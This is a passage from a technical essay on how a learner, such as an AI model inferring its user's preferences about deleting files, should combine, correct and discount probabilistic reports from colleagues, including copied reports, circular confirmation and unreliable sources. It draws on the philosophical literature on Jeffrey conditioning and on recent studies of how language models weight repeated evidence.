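Multiplicative pooling combines the assistant's 40% and the colleague's 80% into 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or 73%. Dividing the top and bottom by Q(not E), the colleague's probability that E is false, gives Field's formula with β equal to the colleague's odds, here 4 to 1. Pearl's method gives the same result if the assistant reads "80%" as a likelihood ratio of 4:1. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that multiplicative pooling always commutes when its results are defined, and that it is the only rule that does so while meeting four conditions. Other rules can still commute in particular cases, as averaging does when both colleagues already agree with the assistant.

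Two of the conditions are fairly easy to accept. Monotonicity requires that, when the other person says 50%, a learner with a higher prior ends up with a higher probability. A learner who defers completely violates this, because they end up at 50% whatever their prior was. Continuity requires that a tiny change in the learner's prior not make the pooled result jump. Pettigrew and Weisberg mention someone who thinks a probability becomes a full belief at some threshold and should carry extra weight from that point on. An assistant that treated anything above 95% as settled might also violate continuity, but that would probably be a flaw in the assistant.

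The next condition is that if the learner and the other person are both at 50%, the result is 50%. This usually makes sense, since neither has anything to tell the other. Pettigrew and Weisberg allow that it can fail, for instance when everyone's ignorance suggests a conspiracy to hide the truth. It could also fail in an office where this user tells her close colleagues whenever she has a strict preference, because a close colleague's ignorance would then be mild evidence that she doesn't have one.

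Symmetry is by far the most doubtful condition. It requires that swapping the two opinions doesn't change the result, so an assistant at 40% listening to a colleague at 80% must reach the same probability as an assistant at 80% listening to a colleague at 40%. Pettigrew and Weisberg acknowledge that exceptions are commonplace, and they limit their argument to parties who are equally competent and well informed. An assistant and its user's colleague are rarely so evenly matched. The assistant's 40% may come from other people's habits, while the colleague has worked with the user for ten years. Or the assistant may have handled her email every day, while the colleague has met her once.

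If symmetry isn't required, many rules commute. The assistant could multiply its odds by the colleague's odds raised to some fixed power. A power of one half turns "80%" into 2:1 and moves E to 0.57, and a power of two turns it into 16:1 and moves E to 0.91. Pettigrew and Weisberg think weighted rules like these may be right for unequal parties. Ignoring everyone also commutes, and so does dividing by the colleague's odds instead of multiplying. Her "80%" would then lower E to 0.14, which might be sensible if she is reliably wrong.

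Much of the proof establishes that a learner at 50% must adopt the other person's figure exactly. A report of "80%" therefore has a Bayes factor of 4 for that learner, and by Wagner's theorem, commutativity requires the same factor for learners who start at other probabilities. The other conditions, including symmetry, fix the factor at 4. A designer who drops symmetry still has a reason to use a constant likelihood ratio for each report, but has to get its size from another source, such as the colleague's record.

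Pettigrew and Weisberg also point out that the idea of a pooling rule brings a fifth assumption, that the result depends only on the two probabilities. This means the result can't depend on the subject or on what the learner thinks the other person's opinion is based on. If the assistant has reason to trust this colleague about files but not about emails, it should use a different formula for each topic. The order of the reports still won't change the result if each formula gives a message a constant Bayes factor.

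One attraction of averaging is that two people who are both at 80% stay there, while multiplying takes them to 94%. The higher figure is right if each has separate evidence and began with no opinion either way, but much too high if they are relying on the same facts. Pettigrew and Weisberg accept that no way of combining probabilities is best for every purpose.

### "Actually, I'm only 60% sure"

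The order of the messages can carry information, though so far it has not. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine interviewing a pundit who gives a serious opinion if you consult him first, but is so insulted if you consult his rival first that he says something wild. Something milder could happen if the assistant told each colleague what the previous one had said before asking for her view. The colleagues' answers would then depend on the order in which it asked them, and it would have to take that order into account when interpreting them.

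A change of mind is more common. Suppose the colleague who wrote "about 80% sure" about files writes again two hours later: "Actually, I'm only 60% sure." There is no message about emails yet. The assistant could handle the correction in three ways:

| What the assistant does with "only 60%" | P(E) before | P(E) after | P(F) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts 0.6 in place of 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
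| Multiplies by 3:2 as well as 4:1 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replaces the 4:1 with 3:2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The middle row is wrong because the assistant became more sure when the colleague became less sure. It treated her revised report as independent evidence. A system that multiplies in a new likelihood ratio for every message will make this mistake unless someone has told it that a later message can replace an earlier one.

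Adopting 0.6 works well here because a correction should overwrite the earlier report. Jacobs characterises Jeffrey's rule as correction and Pearl's as improvement, although by correction he means the learner's adjustment to a surprising state of affairs, not a speaker taking back her words. If nothing else has arrived in between, an assistant that adopts 0.8 and then 0.6 ends with exactly the beliefs it would have had if the colleague had initially said 60%.

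If another message arrives between a report and its correction, the correction no longer undoes everything. Suppose the assistant adopts 0.8 for E, then 0.6 for F from the other colleague, and then 0.6 for E. It ends with F at 0.52. If the first message had said 60%, F would have ended at 0.60. F differs because the original 80% had raised it to 0.67, so the assistant took the message about emails as evidence against F, and correcting E later did not reverse that reading.

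Replacing a likelihood ratio avoids this. Going from 4:1 to 3:2 means multiplying the odds on E by 3/8, and the assistant can do that at any point. With the message about emails also in, E goes from 0.76 to 0.54 and F from 0.72 to 0.64, the same values as if the colleague had said 60% from the start. The assistant does need to have kept a record of which ratio came from which message. (Jonathan Weisberg argues that rules which commute run into trouble of another kind when the learner finds out that a source was unreliable.)

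An assistant that conditions on the messages would treat "80%" at noon and "only 60%" at two as one piece of evidence, and estimate how much more probable that exchange is if E is true than if E is false. If her later figure sums up everything she knows, the earlier one adds nothing and the assistant can use the ratio for "60%" alone. But if, for example, she went to the user's desk at one o'clock and came back with doubts, the correction might deserve more weight than an offhand "60%" would.

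It isn't always clear whether a message is a correction. "Actually" and "only" strongly suggest one, whereas "I also asked her deputy, who's about 60% sure" reports a separate opinion. A bare "60%" could be either. If the assistant thinks such a message is 90% likely to be a replacement, it can weight the two results accordingly, which puts the probability of E at 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.53. Jacobs raises the possibility of mixing the results of Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's in a similar way, with a weight for how novel the evidence is, but he calls one reading of that weight very speculative. In a conversation, the weight is simply the probability that the speaker meant to replace her earlier statement.

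### When the preference itself changes

People also change what they want. If a colleague says in March that the user wants to be asked about deletions, and another says in October that she probably doesn't, both may be right, in which case the second colleague isn't correcting the first.

E then refers to two different facts. An assistant that multiplies ratios for a single E counts a report from years ago as fully as one from this morning. If it instead adopts the latest figure, it discards all earlier reports, even when the latest one is vague. It needs one claim about her preference in March and another about her preference in October, linked by the chance that the preference changed in between.

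Suppose this chance is 20% in either direction. In March, a colleague's "80% sure" has a likelihood ratio of 4:1 and raises the probability of E from 0.40 to 0.73. By October, with no further reports, the probability has fallen to 0.64 because what was true in March may no longer hold. Another colleague then says she is 60% sure the user doesn't want to be asked, a ratio of 2:3, which lowers the probability to 0.54. If the doubtful report had come in March and the confident one in October, the final probability would have been 0.71. An assistant that ignored the dates would have reached 0.64 in either order.

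The order in which the user sent the messages affects the result here, even though every step is ordinary Bayesian updating with constant ratios, because each message is evidence about the user at a particular time. The order in which the assistant reads them still doesn't matter. If the assistant finds the March email in a spam folder in November, it should treat the email as evidence about the user in March and reach the same beliefs it would have had if the email had arrived on time.

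## Repeated, shared and copied reports

Suppose the colleague's email, "I'm about 80% sure she'd want you to ask before deleting files", reaches the assistant twice because her mail program sent it again. If the assistant adopts stated figures, it sets the probability of E, the claim that the user wants to be asked, to 0.8 again, which changes nothing. If it instead multiplies its odds by 4:1 for every message, the second copy raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.91, and a third would raise it to 0.98.

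Adopting the reported figure gives the right answer here, but it fails when the reports are independent. Suppose the second email comes from another colleague, who has never discussed the user with the first and has her own reasons for saying 80%. Adopting her figure leaves E at 0.8, as if she hadn't written. Two independent messages that each favour E by 4:1 should raise it to 0.91. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) call this effect "synergy" in *Updating on the Credences of Others*.

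The assistant receives the same two numbers in both cases, so no formula that uses only those numbers can get both right.

### Garber's objection to Field

Garber's 1980 objection to Field's fixed Bayes factors is an instance of this problem. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* gives a numerical version. A glimpse of a tablecloth in a dim room raises someone's confidence that it is green from 20% to 40%, a Bayes factor of 8/3. She looks again a moment later and has an identical experience. If the factor depends only on the stimulus, her confidence rises to 64% after the second glimpse and 97% after the fifth, although looking repeatedly in the same bad light tells her hardly anything new about the colour.

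Wagner replied that we learn nothing new from a repeated glance, so every factor after the first is 1. That seems right, but it gives up Field's idea that the factor measures the stimulus, because the same stimulus now has a factor of 8/3 on one occasion and 1 on the next. In 1999 Frank Döring described a case in which the factor differs between people. Two people see a shirt under neon light, and it looks the same bluish green to both. The one who was confident that it was blue becomes less confident of that, while the one who doubted it becomes more confident that it is blue.

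Wagner's theorem about order is consistent with his reply, because both of Garber's glimpses are about the same partition. A learner can therefore give the first glimpse its full weight and the repeat none, and still reach the same probabilities whichever glimpse came first.

It is harder to explain how the learner knows that a glimpse is a repeat, since her 40% alone doesn't show it. *The input problem* argues that her memory may not help either, because on Jeffrey's view she has no sentence that describes the earlier experience precisely. The second glimpse can also differ from the first without giving her new evidence about the cloth, as when a cat has come out from under the table. An assistant that stores its messages can at least compare two emails word for word, but that won't reveal a repeat when a colleague passes on an old report in new words.

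For messages, probability theory gives a definite rule. If M₁ and M₂ are the two messages, their combined likelihood ratio is

[P(M₁ | E) / P(M₁ | not E)] × [P(M₂ | E, M₁) / P(M₂ | not E, M₁)]

The second factor measures how much M₂ adds once M₁ has arrived. It is 1 for a duplicate and 4 for a report from an independent colleague. Pearl's method normally assumes that reports are independent, so, as Peng and colleagues point out, one report never changes the ratio of another. If the reports are not independent, the designer has to add an arrow to the network from one report to the other, or arrows from a shared source to both.

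### Removing the reporter's prior

A colleague's 80% may include something the assistant already knows. Suppose they both know that about 40% of people want to be asked about deletions. The colleague started from that figure, heard the user complain about a lost folder, and ended at 80%. To find out what the complaint was worth, without counting the general figure twice, the assistant should divide the odds she reports by the odds she started from:

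| Colleague's probability before the complaint | What her "80%" is worth | Assistant's P(E), starting from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6:1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 4:1 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 12:7 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 1:1 | 0.40 |

Double counting can make a learner less confident of a claim than it should be. In the top row, the shared prior for E is below 50%, so an assistant that doesn't divide it out ends at 0.73, which is too low. The mistake is easier to see if the colleague knows only the general figure and says "40%", or odds of 2:3. Dividing by her starting odds, also 2:3, gives a ratio of 1:1, which correctly leaves the assistant's probability for E unchanged. Using 2:3 as the ratio would lower it.

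The top row also shows when adoption is right. The colleague started from the same probability as the assistant and has already done the calculation it would do, so the assistant can take over her answer. This works only for the first colleague. If a second colleague also started at 0.4 and reached 80% on separate evidence, her report would contribute another factor of 6:1 and raise the probability of E to 0.96.

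*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) discusses Dietrich's result that, for opinions about objective chances, multiplicative pooling in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. In the assistant's case, multiplying by the colleague's stated odds has this effect if she started at 50%.

Division can also remove too much. If the colleague began at 0.7 because she had seen how carefully this user treats her paper files, that 0.7 reflects evidence the assistant lacks. The assistant should divide out only the part of her starting point that rests on information they share. She probably can't say exactly what that part is, but asking her "What would you have guessed about someone you'd never met?" gets closer to it than asking "What did you think before?"

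### Two colleagues and one source

Now suppose each colleague would write "about 80% sure" with probability 0.8 if E is true and 0.2 if E is false, but half the time the second colleague copies the first instead of thinking for herself.

| | If E is true | If E is false |
|---|---|---|
| First colleague writes it | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second writes it too, by copying | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second writes it too, by her own judgement | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
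| **Both write it** | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

The two messages together have a likelihood ratio of 0.72/0.12, or 6:1, which puts the probability of E at 0.80. The ratio would be 16:1 if the colleagues were independent and 4:1 if the second always copied the first. The average of those two ratios, 10:1, is too high because agreement is itself a sign of copying, especially if E is false, since two independent colleagues would rarely make the same mistake. Even a 10% chance of copying cuts the second message's likelihood ratio from 4:1 to about 2.9:1.

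Someone who copies a report never disagrees with it, though. If the second colleague writes that she is about 80% sure the user would *not* want to be asked, the assistant knows she thought for herself. It can count her message in full, which returns E to 0.40.

For a single message, only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters, but when copying is possible, their sizes matter too. Suppose each colleague would write such a message with probability 0.04 if E is true and 0.01 if it is false. One message still has a likelihood ratio of 4:1 in favor of E, but the pair together has a ratio of only 4.1:1. Two people seldom write the same unusual message independently, so copying becomes the better explanation. A teacher who finds the same strange mistake in two essays suspects copying for the same reason.

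Two people can also depend on one source without copying each other. If both colleagues heard the user say something at lunch, either may have misheard, so a second report makes it clearer what she said but doesn't show whether she meant it. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate what such reports are worth when each is right 65% of the time. If the correlation between two reports being right is 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent ones, and however many people repeated the source, their reports would be worth less than 1.8. At a correlation of 0.6, three agreeing reports are worth 1.27 independent ones, and at 1 they are worth exactly one.

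Consulting other AI models instead of relying on office gossip may not give the assistant independent reports. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or a base architecture. The correlation was also higher among the more accurate models, so more accurate advisers may not be more independent.

### When the reporter is repeating the learner

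After the first email, the assistant asks a third colleague, "I think there's a 73% chance she'd want me to ask. What do you think?" He has no idea, trusts the assistant and replies, "Yes, about 73%." If the assistant treats his reply as evidence with odds of 8:3, the probability of E rises to 0.88. If it tells him the new figure and he agrees again, the probability reaches 0.98. Each round squares the odds, although neither of them has learned anything about the user. If the assistant had started at 0.4, the same exchange would have lowered the probability to 0.31 and then to 0.16.

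The remedy is again to divide out the reporter's starting point, which here was the assistant's own message. His reply has a likelihood ratio of 8:3 divided by 8:3, or 1:1, so it leaves the assistant's probability unchanged. If he had answered "more like 85%", the ratio would have been 17:8, and the assistant would have ended at 0.85.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) mention in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* that engineers call this kind of inadvertent reuse "data incest". Such reuse is easy to miss in an office. For example, the assistant's guess goes into the minutes of a meeting, somebody reads the minutes, and months later that person's email seems to confirm the guess.

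### Belief propagation and loops

In belief propagation, Pearl's algorithm for Bayesian networks, each node sends its neighbours messages that combine its own evidence with the messages it has received. To prevent echoes, the message to each neighbour leaves out whatever that neighbour sent.

Three people discussing E can follow the same rule. Ann has evidence worth 4:1, Bob has separate evidence worth 3:2, and Carol has none. Ann and Carol each talk only to Bob. Ann tells Bob 4:1, and Bob multiplies it by his own 3:2 and tells Carol 6:1. When Carol replies to Bob, she leaves out what he told her, so she has nothing to add. Bob likewise tells Ann only his own 3:2. All three end up with 6:1, which is what the evidence supports.

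The rule fails if Ann and Carol also talk to each other. Ann sends her 4:1 to Bob, who includes it in the 6:1 he sends to Carol, and Carol passes the 6:1 to Ann. Carol has followed the rule, since she got the figure from Bob. Ann's evidence also travels the other way, through Carol to Bob, and returns to her in another 6:1. After one lap in each direction, Ann multiplies her own 4:1 by the two 6:1 messages and arrives at 144:1, and further laps make the error worse.

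On a tree, where only one path connects any two nodes, a piece of evidence can't reach the same node twice, so belief propagation gives exact answers. Engineers also use it on networks with loops, for example to decode error-correcting codes, because messages often weaken enough at each step for the estimates to settle on useful values. Merging variables into larger groups until the groups form a tree gives exact answers on these networks too. The software that Peng and colleagues used does this, but the computation required can grow very quickly with the size of the groups.

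Ann, Bob and Carol can solve this more easily by passing on a list of evidence instead of a total. If Carol tells Ann "4:1 from the remark you heard, and 3:2 from what Bob saw", Ann can cross out the first item.

### When nobody knows who copied whom

Often no such list exists. Shao and colleagues describe a family of engineering rules for such cases that deliberately discard some information to avoid overconfidence. The best known is covariance intersection, which merges two measurements whose errors may be correlated. It gives the measurements weights that sum to one, so merging a measurement with itself doesn't make it look more precise. A similar rule for the assistant would raise each likelihood ratio to a power, with the powers summing to one. With equal powers, two reports of 4:1 give 4:1, but reports of 4:1 and 3:2 give only about 2.4:1, which is weaker than the 4:1 report alone.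 The assistant could instead keep only the strongest report, though with many reporters that rewards whoever exaggerates most.

Shao and colleagues measured what it costs to count each source once. They used two sources with three reports each, and compared simple rules with the exact answer. The table gives the typical error of each rule (the root mean square) in percentage points:

| Rule | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
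|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all six reports | 0 | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| Count only the first report from each source | 21 | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| Count each source's majority view once | 14 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The majority rule does better than the first-report rule whenever they differ, so a designer who wants to count each source once shouldn't discard the later reports. But counting every report is best if the reports are independent.

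Caution about evidence can make the assistant less cautious with the user's files. A rule that discounts agreement among reports keeps the probability of E closer to the assistant's prior of 0.4, and a lower probability makes the assistant more likely to delete something without asking.

### How people handle shared sources

People overcount shared information even when they know how it is shared. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid participants to estimate an unknown number from computer-generated hints. One group saw four independent hints. The other saw the first hint and its average with each of the other three. Participants in the second group could recover the original hints with simple arithmetic, so both groups had the same information.

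Suppose the four hints are 100, 200, 200 and 200, which average 175. The second group sees 100, 150, 150 and 150. Simply averaging these numbers gives 137.5, because every one of them includes the first hint.

Enke and Zimmermann scored participants from 0 (full correction) to 1 (no correction). The median was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw the averages and 0.05 among the 47 who saw independent hints. In the example, a score of 0.68 means an answer of about 150. Higher stakes, which nearly doubled average earnings, hardly lowered the median (0.65). In a simpler version of the task, the median was 0.00, although individual scores still varied widely. So most people seem able to make the correction but don't think of it, or don't manage it, when the problem is complicated.

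Yousif, Aboody and Keil found a similar failure with written reports in *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019). In four experiments, participants were as confident in a conclusion when several articles drew it from one primary source as when it rested on several independent sources. A later replication, described in Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"*, used articles for and against a fictional tax policy and asked participants whether the policy would improve the economy.

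Participants may be equally confident because they give too much credit to repetition, or because they give too little to independent sources, suspecting that experts share data and methods anyway. *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2021) at least partly supports the second explanation. In its three experiments, the illusion appeared when participants couldn't tell whether the primary sources were independent. This makes the behaviour seem more reasonable, but the people a learner asks may still have counted one source several times in the figures they give.

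### How language models handle copies

The best current models can make the correction if the prompt states exactly how the reports depend on each other. Shao and colleagues gave models 2,976 problems of the kind described above, with the reliability and correlation stated in the prompt. At a correlation of 0.3, the correct weight for three agreeing reports is 1.70, which is what Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave them. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them 2.64, and when the reports were perfect repeats it gave them 2.91 instead of 1. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight and stayed too close to its prior.

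Developers often instruct models to count each source only once, to prevent overcounting. This instruction reduced accuracy when the reports were independent. Opus and Sol had been almost exactly right without it, but following it strictly raised their typical error to 21 points. It made Haiku less accurate at low correlations and more accurate at high ones.

Those models could calculate the discount because the prompt contained all the numbers. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave older models a more realistic task, with news reports and no stated reliabilities. They invented 80 false claims about invented people and recorded how many each model accepted as true:

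| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies with a note that they share one source | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4 treated the copies as confirmation and largely ignored the note. Part of the effect came from the number of outlets. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%.

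The note did change Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, but too much. Three copies of one report should be about as convincing as the report alone, which the model had accepted 64% of the time. With the note, it accepted none of the claims and called 90% of them false. When Metales and colleagues also allowed it to answer "unsure", it always did, which is far more sensible. An assistant that overcorrected in the same way would ignore the lunch remark shared by two colleagues.

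Formatting alone can change how much weight a model gives to evidence. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small models the same 160 words in the same order, either as one record or as four. Splitting one source into four records moved the models 10 to 33 percentage points further towards the answer those words supported. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 open-weight models generally preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals, but that repeating the less credible side's information could reverse this preference. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

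Some results that look like a discount for dependence probably have another cause. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found that successive pieces of evidence had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. It also found that models give too little weight to their beliefs from before the latest message, between 0.20 and 0.65 of the correct weight on arithmetic problems. This alone would produce the shortfall. If the weight is 0.4, the second report shrinks the effect of the first to 0.4 of its original size, and two equal reports have 1.4 times the effect of one, whether or not they are independent.

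Huang and colleagues tried to train two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to distinguish new observations from repeated ones. Each training example marked which reports introduced a new observation and which only relayed an old one. The training rewarded a model for keeping its answer after a relay and for changing it by the right amount after a new observation. Eight relays of a single observation changed the models' odds by an average factor of about three with ordinary training, but only about 1.1 with the new method. The models still responded to new observations about as accurately as before. In a simulation where people repeated the model's own conclusions back to it, drift also fell by more than half. But in all these tests, the prompt specified where each report came from.

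### What to record about each report

Liu and colleagues prove that no method can always work out this information from the text, because the same words can come from independent sources in one situation and from a shared source in another. For example, two people might both write "about 80%" in an email whether or not they had talked first. Software can detect some copying, but Metales and colleagues found that a standard text-similarity detector, which caught 92% of lightly edited news reprints, caught none of the 600 articles that language models had reworded.

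The assistant therefore has to ask, and store the answers with the message:

| What to record | Example | The mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Sender, time and exact words | Colleague A, Monday 9:02, "about 80% sure" | Counting a re-sent email twice |
| The original observation behind the claim | The user's remark at lunch on Friday | Counting one remark once for each person who heard it |
| The reporter's estimate without that observation | "I'd have guessed 40%" | Counting shared background knowledge twice |
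| What the assistant had already told the reporter | "73%", in Thursday's minutes | Taking its own opinion as confirmation |
| The likelihood ratio it used | 6:1 | Being unable to remove or replace the report later |

The assistant should record the original observation separately for each claim. One email may repeat the lunch remark about files and also report something about emails that the colleague saw herself. If the assistant marked the whole message as a copy, it would lose the new observation.

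Most colleagues could answer a short question like "Did she tell you that herself?" If a colleague doesn't reply, the assistant can estimate the chance that the colleague was copying and note in the record that the figure is a guess. In the earlier example, a chance of one half made two messages worth 6:1.

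## Finding out later that the source was unreliable

Suppose the assistant asks a colleague whether the user wants it to ask before deleting files, and he says yes. A week later it learns that he has never worked with the user and was guessing. If it recorded how much weight it gave his answer, it can remove that weight manually, but someone has to decide when to do so, and how much to remove if he was only probably guessing. It would be better if the update rule could handle such news itself, but in 2009 Jonathan Weisberg argued that neither Jeffrey's rule nor ordinary conditioning can.

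### The jelly bean and the proof

Weisberg's example is the jelly bean seen under tricky lighting. Suppose the observer is at first 50% confident that the bean is red, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the lighting is tricky and could make it look any colour. The bean looks red, and her confidence rises to 95%. (*How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, by Gallow, gives these figures for a cube.) If she then learns that the lighting is tricky, her confidence should fall back to 50%. Philosophers call this loss of support undercutting.

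A rigid update on the bean's colour makes this impossible, and the proof is short. Write R for "the bean is red" and T for "the lighting is tricky". Before she looks, the lighting has no bearing on the colour:

P(T | R) = P(T | not R) = P(T)

A rigid update changes neither conditional probability:

P′(T | R) = P(T | R) and P′(T | not R) = P(T | not R)

So P′(T | R) and P′(T | not R) both still equal P(T), which means the lighting is still independent of the colour. Independence is symmetric, so P′(R | T) = P′(R) = 0.95. If she then becomes certain that the lighting is tricky, she remains 95% confident that the bean is red.

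The proof applies to testimony as well as eyesight. Before the colleague speaks, whether he knows the user has no bearing on E, the claim that she wants to be asked about deletions. If the assistant then treats his "yes" as a rigid update on E, his reliability remains irrelevant to E, so nothing it later learns about him can change its confidence in E.

### Order or background beliefs

Suppose the colleague's "yes" would raise the assistant's probability for E from 0.40 to 0.62, but the assistant also learns that he was guessing. If it learns this before hearing his answer, it should give the answer no weight and leave the probability at 0.40. If it hears the answer first and makes a rigid update on E, the probability stays at 0.62 even after it learns that he was guessing.

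Fixed Bayes factors remove this order effect, as they did for reports about files and emails. But the colleague's "yes" must multiply the odds on E by the same factor even when the assistant already knows he is guessing, so the probability of E ends at 0.62 in both orders.

This is Weisberg's dilemma. The weight of a piece of evidence should depend on the learner's background beliefs, which philosophers call confirmational holism, and the order of the evidence should not matter. A learner that makes rigid updates on E alone can meet either requirement but not both.

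### Putting the reporter into the model

The assistant can avoid the dilemma by treating the colleague's reliability as something it is uncertain about, along with E. Suppose there is a 70% chance that he is informed. If he is, he says "yes" 80% of the time when E is true and 20% of the time when it is false. If he isn't, he says "yes" half the time either way. The assistant now has four possibilities, and it multiplies each one's probability by the chance of a "yes":

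| | Before | Chance of "yes" | Product | After "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, E true | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.224 | 0.49 |
| Informed, E false | 0.42 | 0.2 | 0.084 | 0.18 |
| Uninformed, E true | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.13 |
| Uninformed, E false | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.20 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | | 0.458 | 1.00 |

The probability of E rises to 0.284/0.458, or 0.62. If the assistant then learns that the colleague was uninformed, only the third and fourth rows remain, and the probability of E returns to its original value of 0.060/0.150, or 0.40. If it learns instead that he was informed, the probability of E rises to 0.224/0.308, or 0.73.

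Weisberg's proof doesn't apply here because the update isn't rigid with respect to E. Before the colleague answered, E and his reliability were independent, so the chance that he was informed was 70% whether or not E was true. His answer made them dependent. The chance is now 79% if E is true and 48% if E is false, because an informed colleague would probably have said "no" if E were false.

Virtual evidence works only if the assistant attaches it to the right possibilities. Averaged over the two kinds of colleague, a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.71 to 0.29, or about 2.4:1. Attaching that ratio to E alone gives the correct 0.62 at first, but it is a rigid update and fails later in the same way as Jeffrey's rule. Attaching ratios of 8:2:5:5 to the four rows succeeds:

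| Method | P(E) after "yes" | If he was uninformed | If he was informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule on E alone, adopting 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Virtual evidence on E alone, 2.4:1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Virtual evidence on E and reliability together | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Conditioning on the message | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

The larger model also handles partial doubts. Suppose the colleague answered two other questions about the user, and the assistant later finds that both answers were wrong when it checks them against settings she chose herself. If he is either informed about all three questions or guessing at all three, the chance that he is informed falls to 25%, and the probability of E falls from 0.62 to 0.48. The assistant gives his "yes" less weight without needing to be told to reconsider it, even though the wrong answers had nothing to do with deleting files.

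### What the replies to Weisberg give up

Most of Weisberg's critics also enlarge the set of possibilities, but they disagree about whether this rescues Jeffrey's rule or replaces it.

Wagner defends the rule by arguing that Weisberg applied it to a partition on which rigidity clearly fails, and that on a suitable partition later news can undercut a belief as Weisberg demands. The learner must still find that partition. Gallow thinks Wagner's treatment implicitly suggests that the observer learns "either the lighting is tricky or the object is red". Conditioning on that claim links the lighting to the colour, but it also raises the probability of tricky lighting from 10% to 18%, although a red appearance was no more likely under tricky lighting than under normal lighting. The observer would make the same change if the object looked green. Someone who knew this could sell her a bet that pays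 $110 if the lighting is normal for $99 before she looked, then buy it back for $90 afterwards, whatever colour she saw.

Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, argues that the learner's confidence need not fall. In his version, someone looks at a sock and becomes more confident that it is red. If her update involves only the colour, and she thought the lighting irrelevant to it, she has no belief that her confidence came from looking. For all she believes, it came from testimony, clairvoyance or a lapse of rationality, so news about the lighting gives her no reason to change it. According to Huber, a hypothesis can undercut a change of belief only if that change also affected the hypothesis. For this to happen here, she must either have already treated the colour and the lighting as dependent or update on a finer partition that includes both.

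The colleague's "yes" affects his reliability in this sense even when it doesn't change the probability that he is informed. If E had started at 0.5, that probability would have stayed at exactly 0.70, but the four rows would still have changed in a way that made it depend on whether E is true.

Huber's reply convincingly defends the rule's consistency, and he accepts that the paradox may limit where the rule applies. But on the finer partition the rule again adds little, because its inputs already settle what to believe about E if the reporter turns out to be unreliable. Brian Miller makes a related point in defence of conditioning. He regards it as only one part of learning from perception, and holds that another part need not preserve independence. Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, also argues that Weisberg fails to show that Jeffrey's rule can't accommodate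 undercutting.

Gallow proposes a new rule instead. The learner lists some background theories B₁, B₂, … and works out what evidence D the experience provides if each is true. It then updates separately within each theory:

P′(H) = Σᵢ P(H | Bᵢ and Dᵢ) P(Bᵢ)

If the lighting is normal, the observer's evidence is that the bean is red. If it is tricky, she has no evidence about the colour. Her new probability for red is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and it falls back to 0.5 if she learns that the lighting is tricky.

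The basic rule never changes the probabilities of the background theories, so the chance that the colleague is informed stays at 0.70 and E gets a probability of 0.63, which is slightly too high. Given the assistant's prior, an informed colleague would say "yes" only 44% of the time, compared with 50% for one who is guessing, so a "yes" is weak evidence that he is guessing. Gallow's revised rule corrects this by raising or lowering each theory's probability according to how well it predicted the evidence common to all the theories. The colleague's "yes" is evidence under both theories here, so the chance that he is informed falls to 0.67 and the probability of E is 0.62, the same as with conditioning.

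The basic rule's results can also depend on the order in which evidence arrives. Gallow solves this by keeping the learner's original probabilities and all of its evidence, and recalculating from the start whenever something new arrives. The learner therefore has to store more than its current beliefs. Huber adds that even the revised rule is a special case of Jeffrey's on a finer partition, which makes it less different from Jeffrey's rule than Gallow suggests. However, the revised rule does provide the new probabilities that Jeffrey's rule leaves open.

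Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, isn't answering Weisberg, but he also proposes an update that isn't rigid. Suppose two people, Al and Betty, each toss a coin, and you learn that at least one landed heads. If a sign merely announces this, the probability that both did is 1/3. If you see one coin land heads but can't tell whose it is, the probability is 1/2. Ordinary conditioning on "at least one landed heads" gives 1/3 in both cases. Yablo's "active conditioning" averages over what the learning event may have shown you:

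new P(H) = Σ (new probability that the event showed x) × (old probability of H if it did)

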